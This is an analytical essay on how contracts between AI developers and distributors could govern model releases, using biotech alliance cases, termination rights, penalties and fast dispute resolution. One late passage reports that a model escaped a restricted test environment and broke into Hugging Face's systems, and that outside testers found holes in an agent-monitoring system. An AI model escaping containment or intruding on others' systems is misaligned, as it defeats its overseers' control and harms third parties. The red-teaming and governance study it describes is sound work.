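Drug companies do let outsiders settle disputed prices, though they don't always require the outsider to choose one side's offer. Genentech and IDEC agreed that an independent investment banker would settle one kind of disputed fee without that requirement. If IDEC disliked the result, it could decline to take part in developing the drug.

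Safety limits lack most of the features that make the method work for prices. Few comparable deals exist to guide expectations. In the cyberattack example, if both companies expected the arbitrator to favor a limit of 1 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the formula would give the offers they made, 0.5 and 1.5 percent. The arbitrator would have to choose one of those two limits, even though one is three times the other.

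The right limit might also lie outside both offers. If the model were safe only at a rate of 0.1 percent or less, the arbitrator would still have to accept a limit at least five times as high. The people a cyberattack would harm make no offer, so nothing in the process moves the offers towards their interests. Real safety plans also have several parts, so an arbitrator might have to accept poor monitoring to get a strict limit, or a loose limit to get good monitoring.

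An AI developer and its partner could still use final-offer arbitration for the money at stake in a safety dispute. If a two-month delay cost the developer $50 million in sales, an arbitrator could choose between the companies' proposals for sharing the loss while someone else decided whether the delay was necessary. Having different people decide the two questions would also make it harder for a chief executive to trade safety for money.

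Disputes about test results need a different method. If Xencor and Boehringer Ingelheim get conflicting results when they test a batch of the drug, a laboratory acceptable to both repeats the tests. Its written findings are binding unless they contain an obvious error, and the losing company pays. An independent tester could also establish whether an AI model helps with a cyberattack in 1 percent of attempts or in 0.4 percent. But this measurement would not settle how much help is acceptable, which was the actual disagreement in the example.

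### Who obtains control

The company best placed to judge a release may not get the final say. Aghion and Tirole (1994) theorized that partners will assign control to maximize the value of the product, as long as the research company has enough money. A research company without enough money may have to give up control to get funding. Lerner and Merges tested this idea on biotech alliances in *The Control of Technology Alliances* (1998) and found that research companies with more money kept more control.

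Their sample contained 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995, each between a biotech company and either a drug company or another biotech company. For each alliance, they counted how many of 25 control rights went to the funder, including the rights to manage clinical trials, to market the product alone and to end the alliance without cause. The correlation between the number of rights the funder obtained and the research company's cash was −0.21. In one of their regressions, a research company with $100 million more in shareholders' equity, in 1995 dollars, gave up about one fewer right.

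The effect persisted when Lerner and Merges, in their *Supplemental Materials* (1998), accounted for the year of each deal and for earlier contracts between the partners. But the regressions explained only about 3 to 10 percent of the variation in control. The evidence on the stage of research was also ambiguous, because funders obtained more rights in early projects, where the theory suggests that the researchers' own efforts mattered most.

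The percentages that Lerner and Merges report imply that the funder controlled the top governing body in only about 12 of the 200 alliances. But the funder had the right to "shelve" projects in more than 90 percent of the 200. Equal votes on a committee are therefore weak evidence of equal power, because the funder often has a separate way to stop the work.

ALZA, a company that developed new ways of delivering drugs, was in an extremely weak bargaining position when it made a deal with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in January 1978. It had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy obtained a large majority on the joint board that approved research projects, eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's own board and the power to block ALZA's other alliances. ALZA's researchers still often evaded or ignored Ciba-Geigy, which shows that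 the formal right to decide does not guarantee real control. Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance in November 1981.

ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided this position by raising money first. Its managers feared that a large partner would drag out negotiations until the company was nearly out of cash. They sold shares to the public in May 1991 and signed an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow that December. ImmuLogic kept many rights, including an equal role in planning how to market its drugs in the United States.

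An AI developer that is short of cash or computing power may similarly give up its safety vote to get them. It needs the money immediately, while the vote may not matter until a dispute arises years later. In a 2019 statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it partnered with Microsoft because it needed "a lot of capital for computational power". The public record does not show what control over releases, if any, OpenAI gave up in return. The largest developers can now raise money from many investors, so the danger is probably greater for smaller ones.

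A company that lacks money can still keep control. Boehringer paid for most of the work on Xencor's antibody in advance, yet Xencor kept the final say over the drug. Boehringer mainly wanted the chance to manufacture the drug later, so it had less need to control the design. Similarly, a cloud company that mainly wants to sell computing power might leave safety decisions to the developer, but one that plans to build its own products on the model has more reason to want control.

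A developer can also give up revenue to keep control. In 1992 Repligen, a small biotech company, wanted to keep control of manufacturing in its alliance with the drug company Eli Lilly. It accepted a royalty of 5 percent of the sales price, lower than the companies had first planned, and in exchange would supply the drug at a price above its expected costs. An AI developer could similarly offer its distributor a larger share of revenue to keep its right to refuse a release, ideally before it needs the distributor's money.

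### The expert panel on artificial general intelligence

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Only OpenAI could start the process, but it could no longer settle the question alone. The published terms do not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them, what evidence they would see or how long they would have to decide.

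OpenAI had a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI, and Microsoft had a strong reason to oppose it. According to OpenAI, its revenue share agreement with Microsoft would last until the panel verified AGI, which would also end any remaining rights Microsoft had to OpenAI's research methods. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20 percent of it, verification would eventually have ended payments of $10 billion a year.

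It is also unclear what the experts would have judged. If the profit-based definition reportedly in the 2023 agreement still applied, the panel would have needed to forecast OpenAI's earnings as much as assess its technology.

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they announced new terms that do not mention a panel and that continue OpenAI's payments through 2030. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyzes the company's business, agrees with Willison that the AGI clause is gone.

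The panel was short-lived, which suggests that companies are reluctant to let outsiders decide a question worth billions of dollars to them. Both companies could replace an unpredictable verdict with a fixed date and a cap, and Microsoft praised the "greater predictability" of the new terms. The companies could remove the panel by mutual agreement, like any other term of the contract.

But the companies may have had other reasons. The same amendment let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company. According to Directions on Microsoft, Amazon had recently announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The companies may have dropped the panel as a minor part of a bargain about cloud sales.

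The panel is not known to have ruled on anything, so its history cannot show whether the experts would have reached a sound decision, resisted pressure from the companies or acted quickly enough, or whether the losing company would have complied. That history is also weak evidence about a panel that reviews individual AI releases, because far less would usually depend on each verdict than on a ruling on AGI. The companies could lower the stakes further by letting a verdict determine only whether and when a model launches, without changing the revenue share or the rest of the licence.

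## Termination rights and lesser penalties

A company that loses a vote or an arbitration can still release the model if the penalty for doing so is small. The most drastic penalty in most alliance contracts is the termination right, which lets one company end the whole arrangement. In drug alliances, companies have mostly used it to force a renegotiation.

### Ways to end an alliance

| Type of termination | When a company can use it | Risk in an AI alliance |
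|---|---|---|
| For breach | The partner has broken an important promise and not put it right in time | The companies argue for years about whether the breach was serious enough |
| For convenience | At any time and for any reason, after a notice period | A company threatens to leave unless its partner drops a safety objection |
| For safety | The product turns out to be seriously dangerous | A company exaggerates a danger to escape a bad deal |

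Termination for safety goes further than a safety stop, because it ends the partner's rights and does not merely halt sales.

A company that receives notice of a breach usually has a cure period, during which it can fix the problem and keep its rights. Roche had 90 days to do so in a dispute with Gilead over the influenza drug Tamiflu, BioWorld reported. Ninety days is reasonable for a company that has underpaid its partner or neglected a product, but far too long for an unapproved AI release. A distributor earning $1 million a day from a model the committee had never seen could sell it for 89 days, withdraw it and keep its licence. An AI contract should give the distributor only hours to withdraw the model, and should treat a second unapproved release as a breach it cannot cure.

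When an alliance ends, the licensed rights normally revert to the company that granted them. A wind-down period gives the partners time to transfer data, finish clinical trials and move patients to another supplier. An AI distributor's customers would also need time to rebuild their products on another model. But if the alliance ended because the model was dangerous, a normal wind-down would keep it in use for months, so the contract needs a separate, much shorter timetable for that case.

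If the distributor has a veto over the developer's own releases, termination for convenience creates a loophole, because the developer could end the alliance and then launch the blocked model alone. The contract could prevent this by keeping any refusal in force for, say, six months after the alliance ends.

### How termination rights discipline a partner

The most thorough study of these rights is Lerner and Malmendier's *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2008, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010). It analyzes 580 contracts, signed between 1980 and 2001, in which a financing company paid a biotech company to do research. The financing company's main worry is that the researchers will spend its money on other projects. The worry is realistic because the typical research company in the sample had signed four other research agreements in the previous three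 years.

If the contract can specify the experiments, the financing company can refuse to pay for anything else. Often the contract cannot specify them, because nobody yet knows which compound to test. Lerner and Malmendier show that in that case the best contract may let the financing company end the alliance at will and, if it does, take broad rights to the research, including side discoveries. The researchers stay on the project because they would otherwise lose those discoveries.

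The right must also be costly to use, or the financing company would end the alliance after good work and take everything. Let *N* be the value of the intended product and *B* the value of the side discoveries. If the financing company ends the alliance, it keeps only a fraction α of *N*, because it has lost its partner's expertise, and can use only a fraction ε of *B*. Let *c* be the extra amount that it pays the researchers if it continues. The threat works when:

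(1 − α)*N* − ε*B* after honest work > *c* ≥ (1 − α)*N* − ε*B* after diverted work

Suppose that honest work produces a product worth $100 million and side discoveries worth $10 million, while diverted work produces $40 million and $30 million. If α is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, *c* has to be at least $14 million and less than $48 million for the financing company to continue after honest work and leave after diverted work. If *c* is $20 million, the company gains $28 million by continuing after honest work and $6 million by leaving after diverted work. It would leave even after honest work if *c* were $50 million, and stay even after diverted work if *c* were $10 million.

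The contracts fit this theory fairly well. Some 97 percent of them included a termination right of some kind, and about 39 percent let the financing company end the alliance unconditionally. Only 11 percent combined an unconditional right with broad rights to the research. That combination appeared in 15 percent of contracts without a clearly specified lead product and 9 percent of the others. Termination rights alone showed no such pattern, which suggests companies see the transfer of property as an important part of the threat.

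Lerner and Malmendier studied the contracts companies signed, not how the companies behaved afterwards, so their results do not show that the threat of termination improved anyone's conduct. They also concede they cannot rule out bargaining power as an explanation, since a research company without a product may have to accept harsher terms.

In their model, the research company is too poor to pay a fine. A research company with money can promise a payment on termination, so the financing company no longer needs to take the side discoveries. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can all afford fines, so an AI contract can fine them in cases where a biotech contract would have to take away property.

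The right to leave also affects a company's power inside the committee. The legal scholar D. Gordon Smith made this connection in *The Exit Structure of Strategic Alliances* (2005), a study of biotech contracts in which partners share control through what Smith calls a "contractual board". Equal votes can produce deadlock, and the company that would lose less by leaving can use the deadlock to demand concessions.

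An unconditional exit right can also help the weaker partner. *Innovators' gains from incumbents* (2021) uses share prices to study such rights. It suggests that an innovator in a failing alliance benefits when its larger partner leaves, because the innovator can then look for another way to sell its product. The benefit is probably greater when the two companies have worked together before, since their history makes an opportunistic exit less likely.

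A contract can prevent a company from using termination to bypass the committee. In *ChemImage Corporation v. Johnson & Johnson*, Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, had ended a development agreement, saying ChemImage had missed a milestone. The contract left it to the joint steering committee to decide whether the milestone had been met, and the committee had made no final determination. After a trial in March 2025, the court held that Ethicon had broken the contract and owed a $40 million termination fee plus interest. An AI contract could similarly require a committee finding before either company ends the alliance over a failed safety test. But a company that expected to lose could delay the finding, so the committee would need a deadline.

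### Gilead and Roche: Tamiflu

Gilead invented Tamiflu and licensed it to Roche under their *Development and License Agreement* (1996). In June 2005, Gilead's *Notice of Termination for Breach of 1996 Development and License Agreement* (2005) accused Roche of neglecting the drug. Roche had promised its "Best Efforts", which the contract defined as the efforts large drug companies make for comparable products of their own. According to Gilead, Roche had let the American advertising budget fall to about $200,000 and had not launched Tamiflu in 43 of the 64 countries that had approved it. Gilead also complained of contaminated batches, one with traces of glass, and of $18.2 million in unpaid royalties that its auditors had identified.

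The letter gives only Gilead's side, though it records part of Roche's defense, which was that Tamiflu was "unique" and that sending many sales staff to visit doctors would not be cost-effective. An arbitrator might have found this persuasive, because "best efforts" leaves much room for business judgment. A promise to release only safe models would be just as easy to dispute.

Gilead (2005) announced on the day of the notice that termination would give it back Roche's rights to Tamiflu. Gilead would not have had the factories to make the drug, and it warned investors in the same announcement that it might not be able to take over manufacturing and supply quickly and efficiently.

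The companies entered arbitration but settled in November, before the arbitrators ruled. Under the new terms (Gilead, 2005), Roche paid $62.5 million and stopped deducting manufacturing costs from the royalties. It also gave up its claim to the disputed $18.2 million, which it had already paid. Gilead gained an option to promote the drug itself in specialized areas of the American market.

Gilead and Roche's *First Amendment and Supplement* (2005) also gave Gilead a formal role in overseeing Roche. It created joint committees for manufacturing, American sales and overall supervision, each with equal numbers from the two companies. Roche had to submit its plans before the meetings. If the members disagreed, Gilead could escalate the dispute as far as Roche's chairman, but at almost every stage Roche's position prevailed if Gilead didn't escalate in time.

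An arbitrator could decide only two kinds of dispute. One was over the annual marketing budget for the ten largest markets outside Japan, under the final-offer rule. The other was over unusual requests from outsiders to make or sell Tamiflu, such as those that might arise if governments threatened to override the patent. The default was reversed for these requests, so the outsider got no licence unless Roche started arbitration.

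Gilead had complained since August 2000 but got the committees only within five months of threatening to leave. This is good evidence that a termination notice can win concessions that years of letters have not. But fear of bird flu also increased the pressure to settle. Roche's earnings from Tamiflu rose 263 percent in the first nine months of 2005, according to IP-Watch's *Gilead Ends Patent Dispute With Roche Over Tamiflu* (2005), so both companies had much more to lose from a long fight. An analyst told BioWorld that prolonging the dispute would have looked bad for both. Without that added pressure, Roche might have let the arbitration continue.

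Roche kept its exclusive licence, and the alliance was still operating six years later, when the companies signed their *Second Amendment to the Development and Licensing Agreement* (2011). Gilead had used its right to end the alliance to negotiate better terms. An AI developer could try the same approach with a distributor that ignored a review, but it would be wiser to secure its committee seats in the original contract, since Gilead had to wait through five years of what it considered neglect.

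### Amgen and Novartis: Aimovig

The American company Amgen and the Swiss company Novartis agreed to develop and sell the migraine drug Aimovig together under two contracts, the first from August 2015, according to *Novartis Pharma AG v. Amgen Inc* (Castel, 2020), a judge's opinion in their later lawsuit. According to Amgen, Novartis had promised not to help develop, sell or manufacture rival drugs of the same type. But in 2015 Sandoz, a Novartis affiliate, had agreed to manufacture one for the company Alder, according to Citeline's *No More Deal?*.

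Novartis told Amgen about the Alder contract in September 2018. Amgen pressed Novartis to resolve the problem, but the contract was extended instead, BioPharma Dive reported. Amgen objected that the extension guaranteed Alder manufacturing capacity through 2023, according to Fox Business' *Why Amgen's Giving Novartis a Headache*. Novartis said the change was a way to end the work, since Sandoz would supply the drug only until then. It accused Amgen of wanting "to keep the Aimovig profits for itself", Stempel and Beasley reported.

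Amgen gave Novartis notice of termination on April 2, 2019, and the companies sued each other. Novartis (2019) insisted that the agreements would stay in force until a court issued a final decision ending them. This proved largely correct, since the two companies were still revising their American agreement in June 2021. Lerner and Malmendier suggest that termination for breach works in practice much like an unconditional right, because a company can terminate first and leave its partner to sue. It did not work that way here, where Novartis had invested $870 million by the time of the lawsuits and had strong reason to contest the termination.

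The companies settled in January 2022, nearly three years after the notice. Under the terms described in Amgen's *Form 8-K* (2022), Amgen took over American sales completely and stopped paying Novartis royalties on them. Novartis no longer had to share the cost of selling the drug in the United States, and it kept the right to sell it outside the United States and Japan. Novartis also took on some development costs that Amgen would otherwise have paid.

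Amgen therefore got much of what it wanted in its home market without winning in court. The settlement agreement is confidential and may include other payments, and no final judgment established whether the Alder contract justified termination. The length of the dispute matters more for AI. If the product had been an AI model, several newer models would have replaced it before the lawsuit ended.

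The case also gives companies a reason not to report their own breaches. Novartis itself reported the conflict, and within seven months its partner was trying to end the alliance. If an AI distributor discovered that a subsidiary had released an unreviewed model, its lawyers might cite Aimovig as a reason to withdraw the model and tell nobody. A contract can reduce this problem by setting a much lower penalty for a breach that a company reports promptly.

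### Why termination is often an empty threat

A threat deters only if the company making it would rather carry it out than tolerate the breach. In the earlier research example, the financing company would leave a partner that had diverted its work because it could still recover half of the product's value. If it could recover only a tenth, it would gain $30 million by continuing, before the extra $20 million payment. It would therefore stay, and researchers who knew this could safely ignore its threat to leave.

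The largest AI partnerships resemble the second case. Anthropic made almost half of its 2025 sales through the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, which also supply much of its computing power. If one cloud company's customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and half of them left when the partnership ended, Anthropic would lose $2.1 billion a quarter, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It would also have to find computing power elsewhere. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept such a loss over one premature release.

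The cloud companies would also lose money from a split. Their influence comes mainly from these commercial ties. Anthropic's share filing describes a class of non-voting stock held mostly by strategic business partners. Under the same filing, a company controlled by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A partner with non-voting shares could not use them to vote out Anthropic's directors for refusing a release, but it could threaten to slow the supply of computing power.

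A company that cares only about money will break a rule when:

gain from the breach > probability of detection × probability that the partner applies the penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a distributor would gain $50 million by releasing a model before the committee approves it, and that the developer would find out 80 percent of the time.

| | Termination | Automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
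| Cost to the distributor | $5 billion | $200 million |
| Chance that it applies after detection | 1% | 90% |
| Expected penalty | $40 million | $144 million |
| Average result of the breach | $10 million gain | $94 million loss |

The payment is only 4 percent of the loss from termination, but it deters the breach because the distributor expects to pay it. The threat of termination would also deter the breach if the chance of the developer carrying it out rose above 1.25 percent. A developer can raise that chance and make the threat more believable, without changing the contract, by finding other distributors before it needs them.

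These figures are illustrative, and companies do not always behave as the formula assumes. A cautious board might refuse to risk $5 billion even at odds of one in 125. But a manager who wants an early launch may receive a bonus for it and change jobs before anyone applies a penalty.

The result also depends heavily on detection. If the developer noticed only 20 percent of breaches, the expected payment would fall to $36 million, and the breach would be profitable again. Harsher penalties can reduce detection by giving the distributor more reason to hide what it did. Halving the payment for a company that reports itself within a day would help when detection is high. With 80 percent detection, a distributor that had already broken the rule could expect to pay $90 million if it confessed and $144 million if it stayed silent. With 20 percent detection, it would do better by staying silent, so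 a discount cannot replace monitoring.

### Lesser penalties

The contract can include several penalties that a partner would be more willing to use.

| Penalty | What the distributor loses | Cost to the developer | Does it stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of one model | Sales of that model | Its share of those sales | Yes, if the distributor switches the model off |
| Withheld updates | Access to newer models | Sales of the newer models | No |
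| Automatic payment | Money | Almost nothing | No |
| Loss of exclusivity or launch priority | Protection from competitors | Little, and it may gain customers | No |
| Termination | The whole licence | Possibly a large part of its business | Only if the distributor stops using its copy |

Suspension should come first because it is the only lesser penalty that protects the public directly. It is also proportionate to the breach, since the rest of the alliance continues. It is weaker when a distributor runs its own copy of the model, because the distributor then has to carry out the suspension. The contract should therefore make the distributor pay a daily amount for as long as the model stays online.

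Withholding newer models is the easiest penalty for a developer to apply by itself, because it still holds them and needs neither a court nor the distributor's cooperation. The threat is strongest while models improve quickly, when a distributor stuck with an old one for six months could lose customers to its rivals. But the developer should keep sending safety fixes for the models the distributor already has, or the penalty would put the distributor's users at risk.

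US courts may refuse to enforce an agreed penalty payment that is far out of proportion to the loss a breach would cause the other company, and an unsafe release may cost the developer little. The companies can reduce the risk of that by writing the penalty as a price, such as a higher royalty on any model that the distributor offers without approval. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom similarly carry more interest during a breach. Receiving the money also gives the developer an incentive to allege breaches that did not happen. Paying it into a fund for independent safety testing instead would remove that incentive.

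Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could instead withdraw its priority for launches for a year, which would be a noticeable but tolerable penalty. If a smaller distributor has exclusive rights, the developer could open part of its market to others, much as Gilead gained the option to promote Tamiflu alongside Roche. However, each new distributor could also release a model too early.

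An automatic penalty should depend on a fact both companies can check quickly, such as whether live users had access to a model with no recorded approval. A penalty for "inadequate safeguards" would lead to the kind of argument Gilead and Roche had over best efforts. A first unapproved release might result in a payment and suspension of the model, a second might also delay the distributor's access to new models, and a third, or any deliberate concealment, might allow termination.

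Most of these penalties work against a distributor. If the developer launches a model on its own service after the distributor has properly objected, the distributor has no updates to withhold. The most practical remedy is a payment, which the distributor could deduct from what it owes the developer. A cloud company could also cut off the developer's computing power, but this would interrupt service for all the developer's customers and be as extreme as termination.

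### What a partner keeps

Reversion works reasonably well for drugs because a former licensee cannot easily keep selling one in secret. Selling a drug requires factories, pharmacies and a regulator's approval, all of which other people can see. An AI distributor that loses its licence may still have the model's weights. It can sign a statement that it has deleted them and let an auditor inspect its systems, but the auditor can confirm only that the known copies are gone, so the developer cannot be sure that none remains in a backup or with a subsidiary.

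A distributor that honestly deletes the model can still keep other benefits from it. It may have fine-tuned the model into its own product, or used the model's answers to train a different one. A contract can forbid using either after termination, and the developer may be able to recognize a fine-tuned copy by its behavior. The developer would find it much harder to prove that a competitor's new model was trained on the old model's answers.

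A developer that has to deliver the weights can keep some control by encrypting them so that the distributor's computers need a new key from the developer every few days. If the distributor ignored a suspension, the developer could stop issuing keys. This would protect against a company that keeps using the weights after losing its licence, but not against one that has already made an unencrypted copy. The developer could also shut down its partner's products by withholding a key, so a distributor would probably accept the arrangement only if the contract limited when the developer could do so.

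## Resolving disputes before the release date

Penalizing a company for releasing a model without approval doesn't settle whether the committee was right to withhold approval. Someone has to settle that before the planned release date, and the usual dispute clauses in drug contracts are far too slow. *Stand and Deliver*, a note on life sciences disputes by the law firm Foley Hoag, reports that senior executives often have 30 to 60 days to resolve a deadlock before either company can start a formal process. Arbitration, a private trial whose result courts will enforce, can then take years. Cases that reached a final award in 2020 at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a leading arbitration institution, had lasted 26 months on average. Biogen Idec waited three years for a ruling on its veto over Genentech.

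Courts can be even slower. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a medical robotics company, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the business met agreed milestones. A lawsuit over the deal began in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Delaware's Supreme Court did not rule until January 2026. The case involved a ten-day trial, more than 30 witnesses and 1.5 million documents.

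AI developers allow little time for review before a release. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had "relatively little time" to examine OpenAI's o3 before its release, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month before it was due. A dispute clause for AI therefore has to require a decision within two or three weeks.

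### One dispute on two timetables

Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on March 1 and plans to release it on March 29. Its contract with the distributor forbids release if the model gives usable help with a cyberattack in more than 0.5 percent of attempts. The developer measured 0.3 percent and the distributor measured 0.9 percent, so the committee deadlocks.

| Date | Ordinary drug-alliance clause | Accelerated clause |
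|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Executives start talks | The distributor files its evidence, and executives start talks |
| March 3 | Talks continue | Talks end, and the question goes to an expert whom the companies have already appointed |
| March 12 | Talks continue | The expert sends both companies draft results |
| March 15 | Talks continue | The companies point out any errors |
| March 17 | Talks continue | The expert issues a binding finding |
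| March 29 | Talks continue past the planned release date | The developer releases the model if it passed |
| March 31 | Talks end, and arbitration starts | |
| May 2029 | The arbitrators rule, if the case takes the ICC's average time | |

Under the ordinary clause, no outsider has looked at the evidence by March 29, so the default outcome decides the dispute. If the release has to wait, the distributor has won a long delay just by objecting. If it can go ahead, the objection achieved nothing. The companies would probably make a deal well before 2029, but the one that benefited from the default would have the stronger position, whatever the evidence showed.

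Foley Hoag suggests a faster procedure for drug alliances, in which a standing panel rules within 60 to 90 days of receiving a dispute. In this example, the panel would rule between May 30 and June 29, still two or three months late.

The accelerated dates only illustrate how the time might be divided. The executives get two days because they can resume talks once they know the facts. The expert gets two weeks, and can meet that deadline only with access to the model from the first day and a single question to answer. A developer could save more time by letting the expert test nearly finished versions. Anthropic has created a 14-day interval before newly trained frontier models can be used for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An expert could start work during such a wait.

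### Who can decide, and how fast

The companies can bring in an outsider in six main ways. The ICC time limits below come from its 2015 dispute board rules and its 2021 arbitration rules.

| Method | Who decides | What they can order | Time | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The companies, with a mediator's help | Nothing | Days or weeks | Any settlement is a contract |
| Expert determination | An agreed specialist | A finding on a technical question | Whatever the contract sets | Ignoring the finding is a breach of contract |
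| Standing dispute board | One to three neutral people | A recommendation or a decision, depending on the contract | 90 days under ICC rules | Ignoring a binding decision is a breach of contract |
| Emergency arbitrator | One arbitrator, whom the institution appoints | A temporary order, such as a hold on the release | 15 days under ICC rules | Courts in some countries will enforce the order |
| Full arbitration | Usually one or three arbitrators | Damages or a final order | 26 months on average at the ICC | Courts in most countries will enforce the award |
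| Court injunction | A judge | An order to stop a release | Hours or days for a temporary order, often weeks for a longer one | Fines, or even jail, for contempt of court |

Mediation works best when each company can give something up, such as in a dispute over who pays for extra tests. It suits safety disputes less well, because a mediator who wants a settlement has no reason to oppose one that trades safety for money.

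Expert determination fits the cyberattack example best because the companies disagree about a measurement. Its weakness is that if a company breaks its contract by ignoring the expert's finding, its partner may still need an arbitrator or a judge to get a remedy. The companies can avoid that step by making a favorable finding a condition of the license, or by having the developer withhold the weights until the expert reports.

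Companies appoint a standing dispute board when they sign the contract. A&O Shearman's *Keeping collaborations on track*, another law firm's guide, explains that the board follows the alliance through regular updates or meetings, so it needs less time to learn the facts when a dispute arises. Hearings are informal and lawyers have a limited role. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that runs an arbitration center, has suggested appointing people who already know the project, such as an expert who reviewed confidential information before the companies signed.

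Companies can get some of the same speed from arbitrators by keeping one panel in place for the whole project. Foley Hoag describes a case in which the parties agreed to this and the panel issued four partial awards in less than a year, or about one every three months. That is quick for arbitration but slow for a model launch. The advantage over a dispute board is that a court can confirm and enforce each award.

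### The record in construction

Most dispute boards have served construction projects. Foley Hoag cites a 2018 study of 512 board decisions from more than 230 projects, which found that the parties took only 6 percent of the decisions, or about 30, to arbitration. Arbitrators usually hear such disputes afresh, so the losing side had a real chance of a different result but usually did not seek arbitration.

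The figure is encouraging, but it measures whether boards ended disputes, not whether they decided them correctly. A builder might accept a bad decision because arbitration would cost more than the sum at stake. Companies that agree to a board may also be more cooperative to begin with, and the 6 percent comes with no comparable figure for projects without a board.

Mistakes in construction disputes are also easier to correct than mistakes in release disputes. An arbitrator can order money returned if a board wrongly makes a builder pay for a month's delay, but nobody can reverse attacks on hospitals' computers if a board wrongly approves a model that helps people carry them out. The construction record is therefore good evidence that companies will accept quick decisions from people they chose in advance, but it gives little reason to think that quick decisions about releases are safe.

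Drug alliances cannot fill the gap yet because, as Foley Hoag acknowledges, dispute boards are not widespread in the life sciences, although several arbitration institutions have written or are developing rules for them. Both law firms earn money by advising on such clauses, so their enthusiasm calls for some caution.

### Questions an expert can answer

An expert can answer questions of fact and technique, such as whether a model crossed a threshold, whether a test was sound, and whether the testers used the version the developer plans to release. The American Arbitration Association's life sciences panel similarly considers drug disputes over trial methods, the reporting of safety signals and data integrity especially suitable for a dispute board.

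In the cyberattack example, the two companies' results may differ only by chance. If each made 1,000 attempts, the developer saw three successes and the distributor saw nine. Even if both ran identical tests on the same model, a gap at least that large would appear about 15 percent of the time. An expert could usually settle the dispute by making 10,000 attempts. A result of 0.3 percent would then have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, and a result of 0.9 percent a margin of about 0.2, so either would fall clearly on one side of the 0.5 percent limit.

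A drug company that wants more data has to recruit more patients and wait, but an expert testing an AI model can often repeat an automated test thousands of times in a few days. Results close to the limit will still be uncertain, so the contract should state which party has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the model is below the limit, a result of 0.45 percent from 10,000 attempts would not be enough.

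Suppose the model passes with 0.3 percent of misuse attempts succeeding, and the expert estimates that criminals will make 100,000 attempts, of which about 300 would succeed. Technical training helps the expert produce that estimate, but it gives no special authority to judge whether 300 successful attempts are acceptable given the model's benefits.

The companies can keep many such judgments out of the dispute by agreeing on limits before anyone tests the model, when neither knows which side a limit will favor. If testers find a danger nobody anticipated, the contract could have the expert decide whether the evidence supports the objection. If it does, the model would stay on hold until the developer has dealt with the problem. This gives the expert considerable power, because deciding how much evidence is enough involves some judgment about how much risk to tolerate.

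### Finding experts with access

An expert who first has to negotiate access will miss the release date. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examine arrangements that would avoid this delay by giving independent assessors much the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as its employees have. To protect trade secrets, the researchers suggest vetting the assessors, supervising their work, limiting what they can take off site, and using cooling-off periods, which typically delay a move to a competitor.

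Two early assessments give some idea of what outsiders can do in a short time. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

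These cases suggest that the accelerated timetable's nine days of testing would be enough to repeat an agreed test, but not to investigate an open question such as whether a model deceives its users. The expert would have to start such an investigation long before a dispute. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend continuous assessment, because models and safeguards change too quickly for occasional visits to keep up.

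A trial in August 2026 showed that an outsider can test a model while the test questions and the model's weights stay secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that keeps data confidential even while processing it. Both sides approved the code before the test questions and weights entered the enclave in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

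An expert could use the same method to run a distributor's private test on an unreleased model. But the trial used standard safety prompts, which are much simpler to run than tests where a model works for hours with many tools.

Experts' independence may be harder to secure than their access, because few people can test advanced models well and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The companies could approve a pool of perhaps five experts when they sign the agreement, require each expert to disclose payments from either side, and choose one at random for each dispute. A company could then reject an expert for a conflict of interest, but not because it expects the expert to be strict.

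### Who controls the release in the meantime

Either default gives one company a reason to stall, so the clause needs a deadline that depends on who caused the delay. Each day the developer withholds access could extend the hold by a day, and a distributor that files its evidence late could lose its objection. If the expert falls ill or misses the deadline, a substitute from the pool should take over, because an automatic release would leave the original question unanswered.

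Emergency arbitrators and injunctions are most useful for enforcing the hold. If the developer announces on March 10 that it will release the model in two days, an emergency arbitrator with 15 days to rule could easily be too late, so the distributor would need to ask a judge for an injunction. US courts generally consider whether the company seeking an injunction is likely to win its case, whether it would suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more, and what serves the public interest.

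The distributor could have trouble showing irreparable harm, because its own losses are mostly financial. It would help if the contract stated that both companies agree an early release causes such harm, although a judge need not accept that. The contract can also spare the judge from deciding scientific questions by requiring an expert's finding before release. A judge may hesitate to rule on whether a model is dangerous, but can readily see that the expert has not yet issued the required finding.

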